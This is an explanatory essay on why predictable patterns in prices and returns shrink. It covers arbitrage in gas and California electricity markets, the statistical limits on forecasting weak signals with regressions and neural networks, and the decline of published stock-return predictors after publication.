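Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also mention road traffic, where predictions can be self-negating. Drivers who hear of a jam on one road take another, which shrinks the difference in travel time between the two. The morning rush hour remains, because people still have to get to work. Commodity markets also combine a gap that people gain by closing with an underlying cycle that they can't avoid.

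### Crops and natural gas

Demand for natural gas rises in winter, when people heat their homes. Suppose that without storage a unit would cost $3 in September and $5 in January, and that storing it in between costs 80 cents, including interest. Traders who buy in September and sell in January raise the September price and lower the January price until the gap is about 80 cents, with prices of, say, $3.60 and $4.40. The spot price still rises by 22% every winter, and a forecaster can rely on that rise. But a trader who buys gas to profit from it spends the whole gain on storage.

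The futures contract for January gas shows no such rise because its price, like that of the September wheat contract, already reflects the season. It costs $4.40 in September, so its expected return is zero. When a futures price differs from the expected spot price, economists usually attribute the difference to risk preferences or market inefficiency. Jha and Wolak (2019) note in *Can Financial Participants Improve Price Discovery and Efficiency in Multi-Settlement Markets* that economists have paid less attention to trading costs.

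Storage limits only expected price rises. If everyone expects the price of wheat to fall by $2 at harvest, owners of old grain will sell it beforehand, but once the stores are empty, nobody can deliver August's wheat in June. The price can therefore fall by much more than the cost of storage. Expected rises can also exceed that cost when storage is full.

Researchers can introduce a false seasonal pattern by joining successive futures contracts into one price series. Switching from a September contract at $3.60 to a January contract at $4.40 adds a 22% jump that no holder of either contract earned. A model trained on the joined series may learn to predict the jump and look very skilful.

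### Electricity as an intermediate case

Storing electricity costs far more than storing grain, so electricity prices keep a strong daily cycle. In California, they follow net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. CAISO reports that prices in 2025 averaged about $38 per megawatt-hour (MWh) but reached $53 in the hour before 8 p.m., when the sun had set and people were at home. This evening peak is easy to forecast, but to profit from it, a trader needs a way to store power at noon and sell it in the evening.

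Trading can more easily close the gap between two prices for the same hour. Most of California's electricity market runs in two stages. A day-ahead market sets prices for each hour of the next day, and a real-time market sets them again close to delivery. With a virtual bid, a firm that owns no power station can sell a megawatt-hour in the day-ahead market and buy it back in real time, keeping the difference. *Algorithmic Bidding for Virtual Trading in Electricity Markets* (2018) cites an argument that such a trader profits if and only if the trade pushes the difference towards zero. All three conditions for removal hold if the market is open to everyone.

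California gave purely financial traders access on February 1, 2011. Jha and Wolak compared prices before and after that date, using data from April 2009 to December 2012. They considered a trader who bets on whichever hour of the day has the largest average gap between the two prices. They resampled the data to estimate a range for that gap, which is also the trading cost at which the bet would stop being profitable.

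| Area | Largest average gap before ($/MWh) | After |
|--|--|--|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 8.29–15.21 | 4.51–7.39 |
| Southern California Edison | 11.73–21.31 | 4.66–8.83 |
| San Diego Gas and Electric | 16.03–36.28 | 6.59–10.74 |

The fall was statistically significant in the two southern areas but not in Pacific Gas and Electric's area. Jha and Wolak also tested 4,316 points on the grid and found a significant fall at 71% of them. They found a significant rise at 4%, about as many as chance alone would produce.

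The pattern across locations makes it less likely that prices converged in 2011 for some unrelated reason. Before the change, owners of power stations could exploit the gap at their own sites by adjusting their offers, but nobody could exploit it at the points where customers draw power. The lower estimate of the gap averaged $10.07 at power stations and $10.72 elsewhere. After the change, the averages were $7.07 and $7.19, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap therefore fell most where traders had previously had no access.

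The gap did not fall to zero. Jha and Wolak could still reject the hypothesis that all 24 average gaps were zero, as one would expect if traders stop when the remaining gap only covers their fees, collateral and staff. They also found little evidence that the gaps from two to ten days earlier helped predict today's. A forecaster would thus find the electricity price easy to predict but the gap between its two versions hard to predict.

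Some critics say financial traders profit from the grid's physical bottlenecks and raise costs for everyone else. Jha and Wolak found no rise in the cost of keeping reserve power during high-demand hours, and fuel costs per MWh in those hours fell by 3.6% relative to other hours. Their later article, *Can Forward Commodity Markets Improve Spot Market Performance?* (2023), reports that day-ahead prices came to reflect real-time prices better at all locations.

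Price gaps can take time to narrow, and they can widen again. *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets* (2001) studied an earlier case, the two main electricity prices in California after the state deregulated its market in April 1998. The prices differed substantially at first and seemed to be converging by the start of 2000, but the gaps widened again from May 2000. The paper suggests that institutional obstacles and traders' incomplete understanding of the new markets may have delayed convergence.

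Batteries let people act on the daily cycle. They charge around noon, when solar power is plentiful, and discharge in the evening. According to CAISO's *2023 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2024), this moderates the extremes in daily prices. By the end of 2024, California had about 13,000 MW of batteries, roughly 26 times as much as in 2020, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). Battery charging has also begun to alter the demand data, making up nearly 10% of midday load in 2025 across the western market that CAISO operates.

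Recent Australian electricity prices are consistent with this. Leitch (2026), in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, compared the 30 days to October 7, 2026 with the same days a year earlier. The midday price rose from around zero to A$25–30 per MWh and the evening peak fell from about A$130 to A$95, so the gap between them roughly halved. However, one month of spring weather is a small sample, and batteries were not the only thing that changed.

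Battery earnings in California also fell, from $78 per kilowatt of capacity in 2023 to $53 in 2024, according to CAISO's *Department of Market Monitoring update* (2025), and to about $44 in 2025. CAISO attributes the 2024 drop largely to lower demand and lower peak prices. Batteries themselves help lower peak prices, but these figures do not separate their effect from that of mild weather.

The daily price cycle will not vanish even with many more batteries, because storage needs a price gap to cover its costs. In CAISO's model a battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in, so power bought at $20 has to sell for at least $23.50, before counting the cost of the battery. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), a study of home batteries, assumes a cost of €40 per MWh for each charge and discharge cycle of a large battery. The average daily price spread in its 2025 data was €124, well above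 that cost, so there was still room for more storage. The study's main point is that simulations exaggerate the strain on local grids if they treat prices as fixed, because every battery then charges in the same cheap hour. In a real market, their charging would raise the price in that hour.

*Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026) reports that demand on Texas's main grid set new records in July and August 2026. Prices stayed low and stable, although they had spiked repeatedly in the hot summer of 2023. Wamsted and Feaster credit a large increase in both solar power and batteries, so arbitrage explains only part of the change. Still, investors who expected price spikes had a reason to build capacity that would reduce them, while nobody had a comparable reason to stop Texans from cooling their homes.

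### Other reasons why demand is hard to forecast

A series can be hard to predict even without traders. Many products sell only now and then, and noise hides their seasonal pattern. Suppose customers arrive independently of one another, and demand doubles in December. If a product normally sells 400 units a week, the December rise accounts for about 97% of the variance in weekly sales. If it normally sells one unit a week, the same doubling accounts for only about 7%, because weekly sales of zero, one or three are all ordinary. Nobody has removed the pattern, though, and it reappears when a forecaster adds up the sales of 400 such products.

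Accuracy scores can also be misleading for slow-selling products. If a spare part sells one unit in 10% of weeks and none in the rest, a forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 0.1, while a forecast of the correct average, 0.1 units a week, has an error of 0.18. A shop that chose its model by this score would favor the zero forecast and never stock the part.

New products have no sales history, so forecasters usually use the sales curves of similar earlier products. This works tolerably for this year's winter coat but badly for a toy that might become a craze. The forecast improves once a few weeks of sales come in.

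The Covid-19 pandemic broke patterns that had held for decades. In the spring of 2020 restaurants closed and shoppers stockpiled flour and toilet paper. A seasonal naive forecast failed in April 2020 because it repeated the normal demand of a year earlier, and failed again in April 2021 because it repeated the disrupted demand of 2020. Forecasters had to decide how much of the old data to discard, much as they do after a change in a financial market. But a supermarket that needed six weeks to learn the new pattern could still use it in the seventh, even if all its competitors had learned it too.

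## What a weak, short-lived signal does to flexible models

A forecaster of returns has to learn a pattern before other traders remove it. The time a model needs depends on the strength of the signal and on how much the model has to estimate. The arithmetic is simplest for linear regression, and much of it carries over to neural networks.

### The ceiling on accuracy

The highest R² that any forecast can reach is the signal's share of the variance in $y = \mu + \varepsilon$. The signal $\mu$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)/\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$, the ceiling is

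$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} = \frac{\text{SNR}}{1 + \text{SNR}}$$

The same split explains why the information coefficient (IC) cannot exceed the square root of this share, as Wan and colleagues show. A forecast $\hat{y}$ made beforehand cannot covary with the noise, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, \mu)$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

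$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, y) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, \mu) \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(\mu)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, \mu) \times \sqrt{R^2_{\max}}$$

The first factor measures the forecaster's skill and cannot exceed 1. The second depends only on the market and the information used. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the hit rate is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\text{IC})/\pi$.

| Highest R² | Highest IC | Hit rate at that IC |
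|--|--|--|
| 0.25% | 0.05 | 51.6% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 60.2% |
| 56% | 0.75 | 76.9% |

Zhang's formula gives a hit rate of about 57% for an R² of 1% because it assumes the forecaster is right equally often on large and small moves. Under the normal distribution, the forecaster is right more often on large moves, so a lower hit rate produces the same R².

### Why accurate forecasts of returns are almost flat

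Suppose a forecaster may multiply all forecasts by a constant $s$ to make the average squared error as small as possible. The best choice is the slope from a regression of returns on forecasts, $s = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})$. After this rescaling,

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(s\hat{y})}{\mathrm{sd}(y)} = |\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, y)|$$

A well-scaled forecast that has a correlation of 0.10 with returns therefore varies only a tenth as much as they do. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 100 basis points, most lie between −200 and +200, while most of the best possible forecasts lie between −20 and +20 and would look almost flat on a chart of the returns.

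Scaling up forecasts too far makes them less accurate. If $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and returns, and $a$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the returns, then R² is $2ar - a^2$. With $r = 0.10$, R² peaks at 1% when $a = 0.1$ and falls to zero at $a = 0.2$. Forecasts that vary as much as the returns have an R² of −80%, although they contain the same information.

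Training a model on absolute instead of squared errors does not prevent flat forecasts. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median equals the mean if the noise is symmetric. A forecast of the whole distribution can still show a wide range of possible returns around the flat central line.

Flatness alone can't show whether a model has skill, because a model that has learned nothing and predicts the average every day is also flat. But forecasts do tend to be flat where predictability is low. Wan and colleagues ran two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos, on 97 public benchmark settings. In the 65 settings where simple fitted models reached an R² of at least 30%, the foundation models' forecasts varied about three quarters as much as the data. In the six where R² was below 5%, they varied less than 6% as much as the data. The models' nearly flat forecasts of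 hourly stock returns fit this pattern.

### The cost of estimating coefficients

Nobody knows $\mu$, so a forecaster has to estimate it, and the estimate contains errors of its own. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, worked out how much these errors cost in ordinary least-squares regression. They took $n$ independent observations of $p$ predictors with a normal distribution, and noise with a constant variance $\sigma^2$. If the true relationship is linear, the estimation errors add $\sigma^2 p/n$ to the average squared error at the predictor values used for fitting. New data bring new predictor values, which add a further $\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n} \cdot \frac{p+1}{n-p-1}$. The sum is

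$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

Noise makes up a share $1 - R^2$ of the variance in returns, so dividing by that variance gives

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} \approx R^2 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{p}{n - p - 1}$$

A weak signal makes the first term small and the second slightly larger. The table below applies the formula to 1,000 observations, or about four years of trading days. It compares a true R² of 1% with one of 56%, the median that simple fitted models reached in the 97 benchmark settings.

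| Coefficients | Out-of-sample R² if the true R² is 1% | If the true R² is 56% |
|--|--|--|
| 5 | 0.5% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 55.6% |
| 20 | −1.0% | 55.1% |
| 100 | −10.0% | 51.1% |

With a strong signal, a forecaster can add twenty predictors to see whether they help and lose less than one percentage point of out-of-sample R² if they don't. With a true R² of 1%, the loss is about two points, twice the entire signal. Each additional coefficient has to raise the true R² by about 0.1 points to offset the error from estimating it.

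Setting the out-of-sample R² to zero gives the number of observations at which the regression stops doing worse than a forecast of the average:

$$n = p\,\frac{1 - R^2}{R^2} + p + 1$$

A regression with 20 coefficients needs 37 observations just to match the accuracy of predicting the average if the true R² is 56%, and about 2,000 if it is 1%. For daily returns, 2,000 observations take almost eight years to collect.

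In the earlier example, traders competing over a known 50-point move lengthen this wait by removing signal from the price. Suppose an outsider needs a regression with twenty coefficients to find the signal they leave.

| Traders | True R² | Days to break even | Years |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 20% | 101 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 243 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 521 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.9% | 1,041 | 4.1 |
| Limit | 1.0% | 2,021 | 8.0 |

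Estimation error usually reduces accuracy more in real data than the simple arithmetic implies. A few observations with extreme predictor values strongly influence the fit, and a model fitted without them predicts them badly. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) accounts for this with an efficiency factor, which equals 1 when all observations have the same influence. In an example with 100 observations and ten predictors, skewed predictors lowered the factor to 0.75, and skewed predictors that were also correlated lowered it to 0.55. With 1,000 observations and twenty coefficients, Tipton's formula gives a break-even R² of 2.2% at an efficiency of 1 and 3.9% at 0.55. Many financial predictors, such as trading volume, are strongly skewed. Returns also violate the assumption of constant noise, because turbulent days cluster.

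### How much history to use

The calculation so far assumes the pattern stays the same while the forecaster collects data. Suppose instead that traders are gradually removing it, so that the true R² is 1% today, but each coefficient was twice as large 1,000 trading days ago and four times as large 2,000 trading days ago.

Least squares estimates roughly the pattern's average strength over the training window, which is higher than its strength today. If the average exceeds today's strength by a fraction $b$, the forecaster loses about $b^2R^2$, in addition to the loss from estimation error. Over a 2,000-day window the average is 2.16 times today's strength, so $b$ is 1.16 and this loss is about $1.35R^2$, more than the whole signal.

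| Training window (days) | 5 coefficients, stable pattern | 5 coefficients, fading | 20 coefficients, stable | 20 coefficients, fading |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −3.1% | −3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| 1,500 | 0.7% | 0.1% | −0.3% | −0.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | −0.6% | 0.0% | −1.4% |

More history always helps when the pattern is stable. If the pattern fades, the small regression does best with about 1,000 days of history, and the large regression has a negative R² at every window length. A forecaster could shrink the forecasts to account for the fading, but would have to estimate its speed from the same noisy data.

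Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, prove a more general version of this trade-off. Apart from constant factors, they bound a model's avoidable error by the sum of three parts:

- misspecification, the error that remains even with the best model of the chosen type
- estimation noise, which grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the amount of data
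- drift, the largest difference between the present market and any period in the training window

A more flexible model reduces the error that comes from a model being too simple, but increases the error that comes from estimating it on limited data. A longer training window reduces the estimation error but tends to increase the error from drift. Capponi and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this drift error.

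One example compares a straight line with a flexible smooth curve. The true relationship is a line whose slope changes by $\eta$ each period, plus a small fixed wave of height $\gamma$ that the line cannot represent. The best window is about $\eta^{-1/2}$ periods for the line and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for the curve. With these windows, the error bound is about $\gamma^2 + \eta^{1/2}$ for the line and $\eta^{2/5}$ for the curve.

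For a wave with $\gamma^2 = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, ignoring constant factors, the line uses about 100 periods and has an error of 0.020, while the curve uses about 250 and has an error of 0.025. If the slope changes a hundred times more slowly, the errors are 0.011 for the line and 0.004 for the curve. The relationship has the same shape in both cases, but the curve, which is the more flexible model, has the lower error only when the slope changes slowly.

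Capponi and colleagues looked for this effect in the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. They compared a ridge regression trained on the latest 64 months with a random forest, a flexible model that averages many decision trees, trained on all past data. In each of the three recessions, the ridge regression did better in more than half of the industries. The models differed in both flexibility and window length, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Industries also fall together in a recession, so the 51 industry results are closer to three independent observations. Comparing two forests with different windows isolates the effect of window length. In several calmer years, such as 1994 and 2003, a forest trained on only 64 months beat one trained on the full history in at least half of the industries.

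They then built a procedure that chooses the model and the window together. Its monthly R², measured against a forecast of zero, averaged 4.9%, which is 14% higher in relative terms than that of the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession its R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long ones.

### From regression coefficients to network weights

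The least-squares formula no longer works when a model has more coefficients than observations, as most neural networks in finance do. Networks could hardly forecast anything if every weight added as much error as a regression coefficient, but many weights have little effect on the forecasts, and training keeps others from fully fitting the noise.

*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) therefore measures complexity by a model's behaviour instead of its size. It calculates how many coefficients a least-squares regression would need to produce the same gap between error on new data and error on training data as the model does. By this measure, a network with a million weights can be simpler than a regression with a hundred coefficients. Capponi and colleagues give a related example in which a class of models with infinitely many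 features needs only slightly more data than a small regression if a few features account for most of the variation.

Ridge regression shows how such restraint works. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and their effects are similar in size. The best ridge penalty then multiplies each least-squares coefficient by about

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{p\,(1-R^2)}{n R^2}}$$

and the expected out-of-sample R² becomes $wR^2$. With 1,000 observations, twenty coefficients and a true R² of 1%, $w$ is 0.34. The R² rises from −1.0% to about +0.3%. With 100 coefficients it rises from −10% to +0.1%. The right penalty thus keeps the model from doing worse than the average, but it also suppresses most of the signal. For a true R² of 56%, $w$ is 0.98, so the penalty hardly matters. A forecaster who shrank the coefficients for returns by only 2% would still have an R² of about −1%.

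Using this kind of penalty amounts to a prior belief that each effect is probably small. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, show that if the coefficients are random draws from a distribution centred on zero with a known spread, no method, including a neural network, can beat ridge regression with the matching penalty. More specific knowledge helps more, because a researcher who knows that only three of the twenty predictors matter can drop the others and estimate only three coefficients.

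Early stopping has a similar effect. A network typically starts with small weights and learns the strongest patterns first, so a forecaster can stop training before the network fits much of the noise. Forecasters usually choose when to stop, or how large a penalty to use, by monitoring the error on held-out data. But a weak signal makes this error unreliable too. If the true R² is 1% and the held-out data cover 250 days, even a perfect forecast of $\mu$ will typically have a measured R² between −1.5% and 3.5%. The forecaster may then stop too late or discard a good model.

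Researchers can also train one model on many stocks, which turns 1,000 days into a million observations for 1,000 stocks. These observations are far from independent, because stocks rise and fall together. Suppose every pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.3, and the predictor is the same for all of them, like an interest rate. For estimating its effect, $N$ stocks are then worth as much as

$$\frac{N}{1 + 0.3\,(N - 1)}$$

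independent ones. For 1,000 stocks this is only 3.3. Pooling helps much more with predictors that differ between stocks, such as each company's own recent return, because comparing stocks with one another cancels their shared movement. Companies in the same industry still tend to move together, however, and pooling works only as far as a predictor has the same effect on different stocks. The error bound from Capponi and colleagues treats all observations within a period as independent, which makes pooling look more valuable than it usually is.

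These methods weaken any simple rule that more weights mean worse forecasts, and some theory even suggests that very large models can do better than small ones if the shrinkage is right. But they do not remove the cost of learning. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on it for ridge regression and extend it to very wide neural networks:

$$R^2_{\text{true}} - R^2_{\text{oos}} \geq L\,(1 - R^2_{\text{true}})$$

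The bound has the same form as the least-squares formula, with $L$ in place of $p/(n-p-1)$. The quantity $L$ measures how strongly the forecasts react to noise in the training data, and a researcher can calculate it from the predictors and the training method alone.

Chen and colleagues use the bound to argue that a low R² need not mean returns are unpredictable. Suppose $L$ is 0.5. If returns were pure noise, the model would have an out-of-sample R² of about −50%. If it scores −20% instead, it must have found some signal, and the bound puts the true R² at 20% or more. For monthly US market returns, their model had a negative R², but the bound implied that at least 20% of the variation was predictable in principle. The best machine-learning models reach an R² of only 1–2% at that horizon.

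This estimate is very large. By their formula, a trader who knew the signal could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 by timing the market. It assumes that the noise has constant variance and is independent of the signal and the predictors. Chen and colleagues rescaled each series by its recent volatility to come closer to that condition. If the estimate is right, traders have left a large signal in the price because they cannot learn it either, and competition explains less of the low R² than the theory of signal removal suggests. The practical problem for someone choosing a model is much the same, because a signal that nobody can estimate from the available data does not improve any forecast.

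### An artificial test of how much data networks need

In real markets, researchers cannot observe the true signal, so they cannot tell whether a network failed because there was nothing to learn or because it had too little data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, avoid this problem by generating artificial returns from known equations. Their 30 settings fall into six families:

- volatility that clusters in time
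- volatility that persists over days, weeks and months
- extreme returns and outliers
- markets that switch between regimes
- jumps that trigger further jumps
- long quiet periods with occasional bursts

Each setting has 50 series of 2,000 steps. The models train on the first 1,200 steps, almost five years of daily data, and forecast one step ahead on the last 400. The score is the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the test data, so lower is better.

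The linear models include AR(1), which uses only a series' own previous value, and a vector autoregression (VAR), which also uses the past values of the other series. Most of the neural networks are transformers, such as PatchTST and Autoformer, which learn how much weight to give different parts of the recent past. The table shows the basic setting of two families.

| Model | Clustered volatility | Regime switching |
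|--|--|--|
| Repeat the last return | 1.127 | 1.004 |
| AR(1) | 0.797 | 0.784 |
| VAR | 0.811 | 0.804 |
| PatchTST | 0.807 | 0.785 |
| Autoformer | 0.863 | 0.876 |

A linear model had the lowest error in all 30 settings, and in 27 of them it was AR(1). But in the first three families, the expected return is constant by design and only the volatility changes. For normally distributed returns, always predicting the average gives an error of about 0.80, almost the same as AR(1)'s error with clustered volatility. The networks could have beaten that only by luck, so these settings measure how much accuracy a model loses by fitting noise.

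The VAR shows that even a linear model can lose in this way. With one lag of each of the 50 series, every equation has 50 coefficients. For 1,200 observations, the least-squares formula predicts about 4% more squared error than AR(1), or about 2% more absolute error. In the five settings with clustered volatility, the VAR's errors were 1.7–2.3% higher. PatchTST did better than the VAR in all five, so its effective complexity must have been lower, even though transformers usually have far more parameters.

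Sun and colleagues also trained the models on 100 to 1,200 steps of data. When the data had clustered volatility and extreme returns, the networks improved until they had about 40% of the training data and then levelled off. More data could not help because the expected return contained no other pattern to learn.

Forecasts of the whole distribution required more data. Sun and colleagues compared six neural models on this task, and DeepAR was the best in 24 of the 30 settings. DeepAR assumes a bell-shaped distribution whose width changes over time, which closely matches the equations behind the first two families. More flexible networks, which must learn the distribution's shape from the data, needed two to three times as much data for comparable results, and some never caught up. Because DeepAR is itself a neural network, this result is better evidence for the value of a correct assumption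 than for a weakness of neural networks in general. Sun and colleagues describe it as a gap between neural and classical methods, though in the latest version of their abstract they write only that neural models "often require more data to match simple baselines".

The exception was the regime-switching family, in which the expected return depends on whether the market is in a rising, stable or falling regime, and the model has to infer the regime from past returns. PatchTST came within 0.2% of AR(1) in the basic setting, and the networks were still improving clearly at the largest training sizes. More history keeps helping in this benchmark because the same three regimes recur with the same average returns. The simulated market has no traders who could recognise a rising regime and buy until the rise was gone.

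## What happens to trading signals after others learn of them

To see how trading affects a pattern in a real market, researchers need to compare returns before and after more traders learned of it. Academic publication provides a date for this comparison for each of the hundreds of patterns in share returns that finance journals have reported.

### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff followed 97 predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). Each predictor is a fact about a company that investors know at the start of a month, such as its size, its past return or whether it recently issued shares. For most predictors, they formed a long-short portfolio by buying the 20% of stocks that should have the highest returns according to the original study and selling short the 20% that should have the lowest.

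| Period | Average length (months) | Monthly return (basis points) | Change |
|--|--|--|--|
| Original study's sample | 323 | 58.2 | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 43.2 | −26% |
| After publication | 156 | 24.5 | −58% |

The changes come from a regression that allows each predictor its own average return. Plain averages give similar falls of 31% and 55%.

Part of any published return is luck, because researchers try many predictors and journals mostly print the ones that worked. This selection bias inflates returns only in the data the researchers searched. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall before publication as the most that selection bias could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the paper and traded on it. The effect of trading could be larger, since some investors see a paper before a journal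 prints it, and the working papers went online about a year before publication on average.

The difference between the two falls was statistically significant (p = 0.024). McLean and Pontiff also rejected the hypotheses that publication has no effect on the return and that it eliminates the return entirely.

When a signal weakens, its R² falls proportionally more than the return from trading it. The return on a long-short portfolio is roughly proportional to the information coefficient, while R² depends on the coefficient's square. If a portfolio earns 42% of its former return and the noise stays the same, R² falls to about 18% of its former value. A model then needs five to six times as much data to find the pattern.

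Other measurements also suggest that traders act on published predictors. Short interest is the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short. In the original samples, it was 0.14 percentage points higher for stocks with low predicted returns than for those with high predicted returns. After publication, this gap grew by 0.32 points, to 0.46. Trading volume in the portfolios' stocks also rose. Before publication, a predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors (with a coefficient of 0.75) and were unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, the coefficient was 0.07 for unpublished predictors and 0.64 for published ones, as one would expect if the same funds trade on many published predictors at once.

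If traders cause the decay, it should be weaker where trading is expensive or risky. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors concentrated in small, volatile stocks with wide bid-ask spreads had higher returns, and mostly still did after publication. The evidence that their returns fell by less is modest, because only one of six measures of trading difficulty, dollar trading volume, had a significant effect on the size of the fall. On a scale from 0 for the least traded stocks to 1 for the most traded, the estimates imply a fall of 21 basis points for a predictor whose stocks average 0.4 and 42 basis points for one whose stocks average 0.6.

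Predictors built only from prices, returns and trading data had the highest returns before publication. Their returns also fell the most afterwards, although the difference from other predictors was not significant. Many neural forecasters use this kind of data.

### Selection bias, learning and cheaper trading

Trading became much cheaper and the number of hedge funds grew in the decades when these papers appeared, so returns might have shrunk even if nobody had read the papers. The competing explanations differ in when and where returns should fall.

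| Explanation | When returns should fall | Where |
|--|--|--|
| Selection bias | As soon as the original sample ends | Relative to the data the researchers searched |
| Learning from publication | Gradually, as the paper circulates | In published predictors and their close relatives |
| Cheaper trading and more arbitrage money | In the same calendar years for all predictors | In published and unpublished predictors alike |

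The timing of the fall suggests that selection bias was not the main cause. One month's portfolio return is almost no help in predicting the next month's, so a return that was due to luck would have disappeared within months. McLean and Pontiff found almost no fall in the first 12 months after the samples ended. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, used a larger set of 207 predictors and found that the average return had fallen by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten.

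The 26% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so Chen and Zimmermann also estimated selection bias in another way. They start from the t-statistic, a predictor's average return divided by its standard error, and write it as

$$t = \theta + Z$$

where $\theta$ reflects the true expected return and $Z$ is luck, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true values for researchers' ideas are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

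$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right) t$$

The t-statistics in the literature are spread so widely that $\sigma$ must be about 3, which means that luck accounts for about a tenth of the typical result. If $\sigma$ were zero, every published result would be luck. Of the 207 predictors, 74 had a t-statistic above 4. If returns were unpredictable, researchers would need about 16,000 attempts to find one such predictor.

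Selection bias accounts for an estimated 10–15% of the original returns, based on three separate studies. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that about 12 percentage points of the 50% long-run fall come from selection bias and 38 from a real decline in expected returns.

It is harder to tell whether publication caused the real decline. McLean and Pontiff compared published predictors with those not yet published in the same month, which removes any change that affects all predictors equally. Returns still fell by 53% after publication. But Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, found a similar fall in predictors that no journal had selected. They formed about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, without economic reasoning, and selected those with a t-statistic above 2 in the years each published study covered. After those years, average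 returns were 49% lower for the selected ratios and 47% lower for the published predictors.

A general drop in returns after 2004 explained much of the fall. Returns on published predictors that the original papers did not attribute to risk fell by 42% after the sample ended. This fall disappeared once Chen and colleagues allowed for the drop after 2004, which they estimated at about 60% of the original return.

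Chen and colleagues also showed the effect of selection bias alone. They sorted stocks into portfolios by the letters of their ticker symbols, such as the A in AAPL, and kept the portfolios that had done well. The later returns of those portfolios averaged about zero.

The automatically generated ratios are an imperfect control group, though. Many of the strongest ones covered the same themes as published work, such as investment, share issues and inventories. A fund that learns from a paper to avoid companies with rapidly growing inventories will also reduce the return on dozens of similar ratios that no paper mentions. The similar decay could therefore come from publication as well as cheaper trading. But in the earlier worked example, lower costs and additional traders both shrink the pattern through trading, so cheaper trading, unlike selection bias, is not a rival to the explanation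 that traders remove signals.

Predictors attributed to risk clearly decayed after publication, although the theory implies that risk premiums should survive it. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and found that 36 of 199 predictors came with a risk-based explanation. Returns on those 36 fell by 71%, compared with 42% for the rest, though the difference was only marginally significant. The decay suggests that either journals had mistaken profit opportunities for risk premiums or the risks had changed.

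### Were the patterns real in the first place?

Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that 65% of 452 return patterns failed a standard significance test. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen disagreed in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023) and traced the difference in results to a series of methodological choices.

| Test | Patterns that pass |
|--|--|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
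| Longer sample, added patterns and different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leaving out patterns that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Subtracting the return explained by exposure to the whole market | 82.4% |
| Standard correction for testing many patterns | 75.6% |
| Joint statistical model of all patterns | 82.4% |

The largest correction after the change of sample and construction is for market risk. A portfolio of low-volatility stocks, for example, may have a low total return but a high return relative to its market risk. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on what the original paper reported. The joint model passes more patterns than the standard correction because it counts evidence for one pattern as evidence for similar ones. If ten related measures of cheapness all predict returns, each is less likely to be a fluke.

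Trading signals can replicate at a high rate and still lose much of their return after publication. Replication tests use long samples that include the years of the original studies, so a pattern that earned 1% a month for thirty years and nothing for the next ten can still pass. Jensen and colleagues also expect returns to fall somewhat after publication because results inflated by luck shrink in later data. The fall they observed was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they leave open whether arbitrage or data mining caused the excess.

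These results concern differences between stocks. Many neural forecasting tests also try to predict the market as a whole, and predictors of the whole market have a much worse record. Chen and Zimmermann describe a re-examination of 21 predictors that had appeared to forecast the US market in real time. Only ten kept the same sign, and none was significant at the 1% level. Selection bias may explain disappointing index forecasts much better than competition among traders does.

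Foreign markets offer another check because most of these predictors came from searches of US data, so selection bias should inflate foreign returns less. According to Chen and Zimmermann, the predictors also appear abroad, with returns about half as large. *Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) compared returns before and after publication for 241 predictors. According to Jensen and colleagues, it concluded that the United States is the only country where returns reliably fell after publication.

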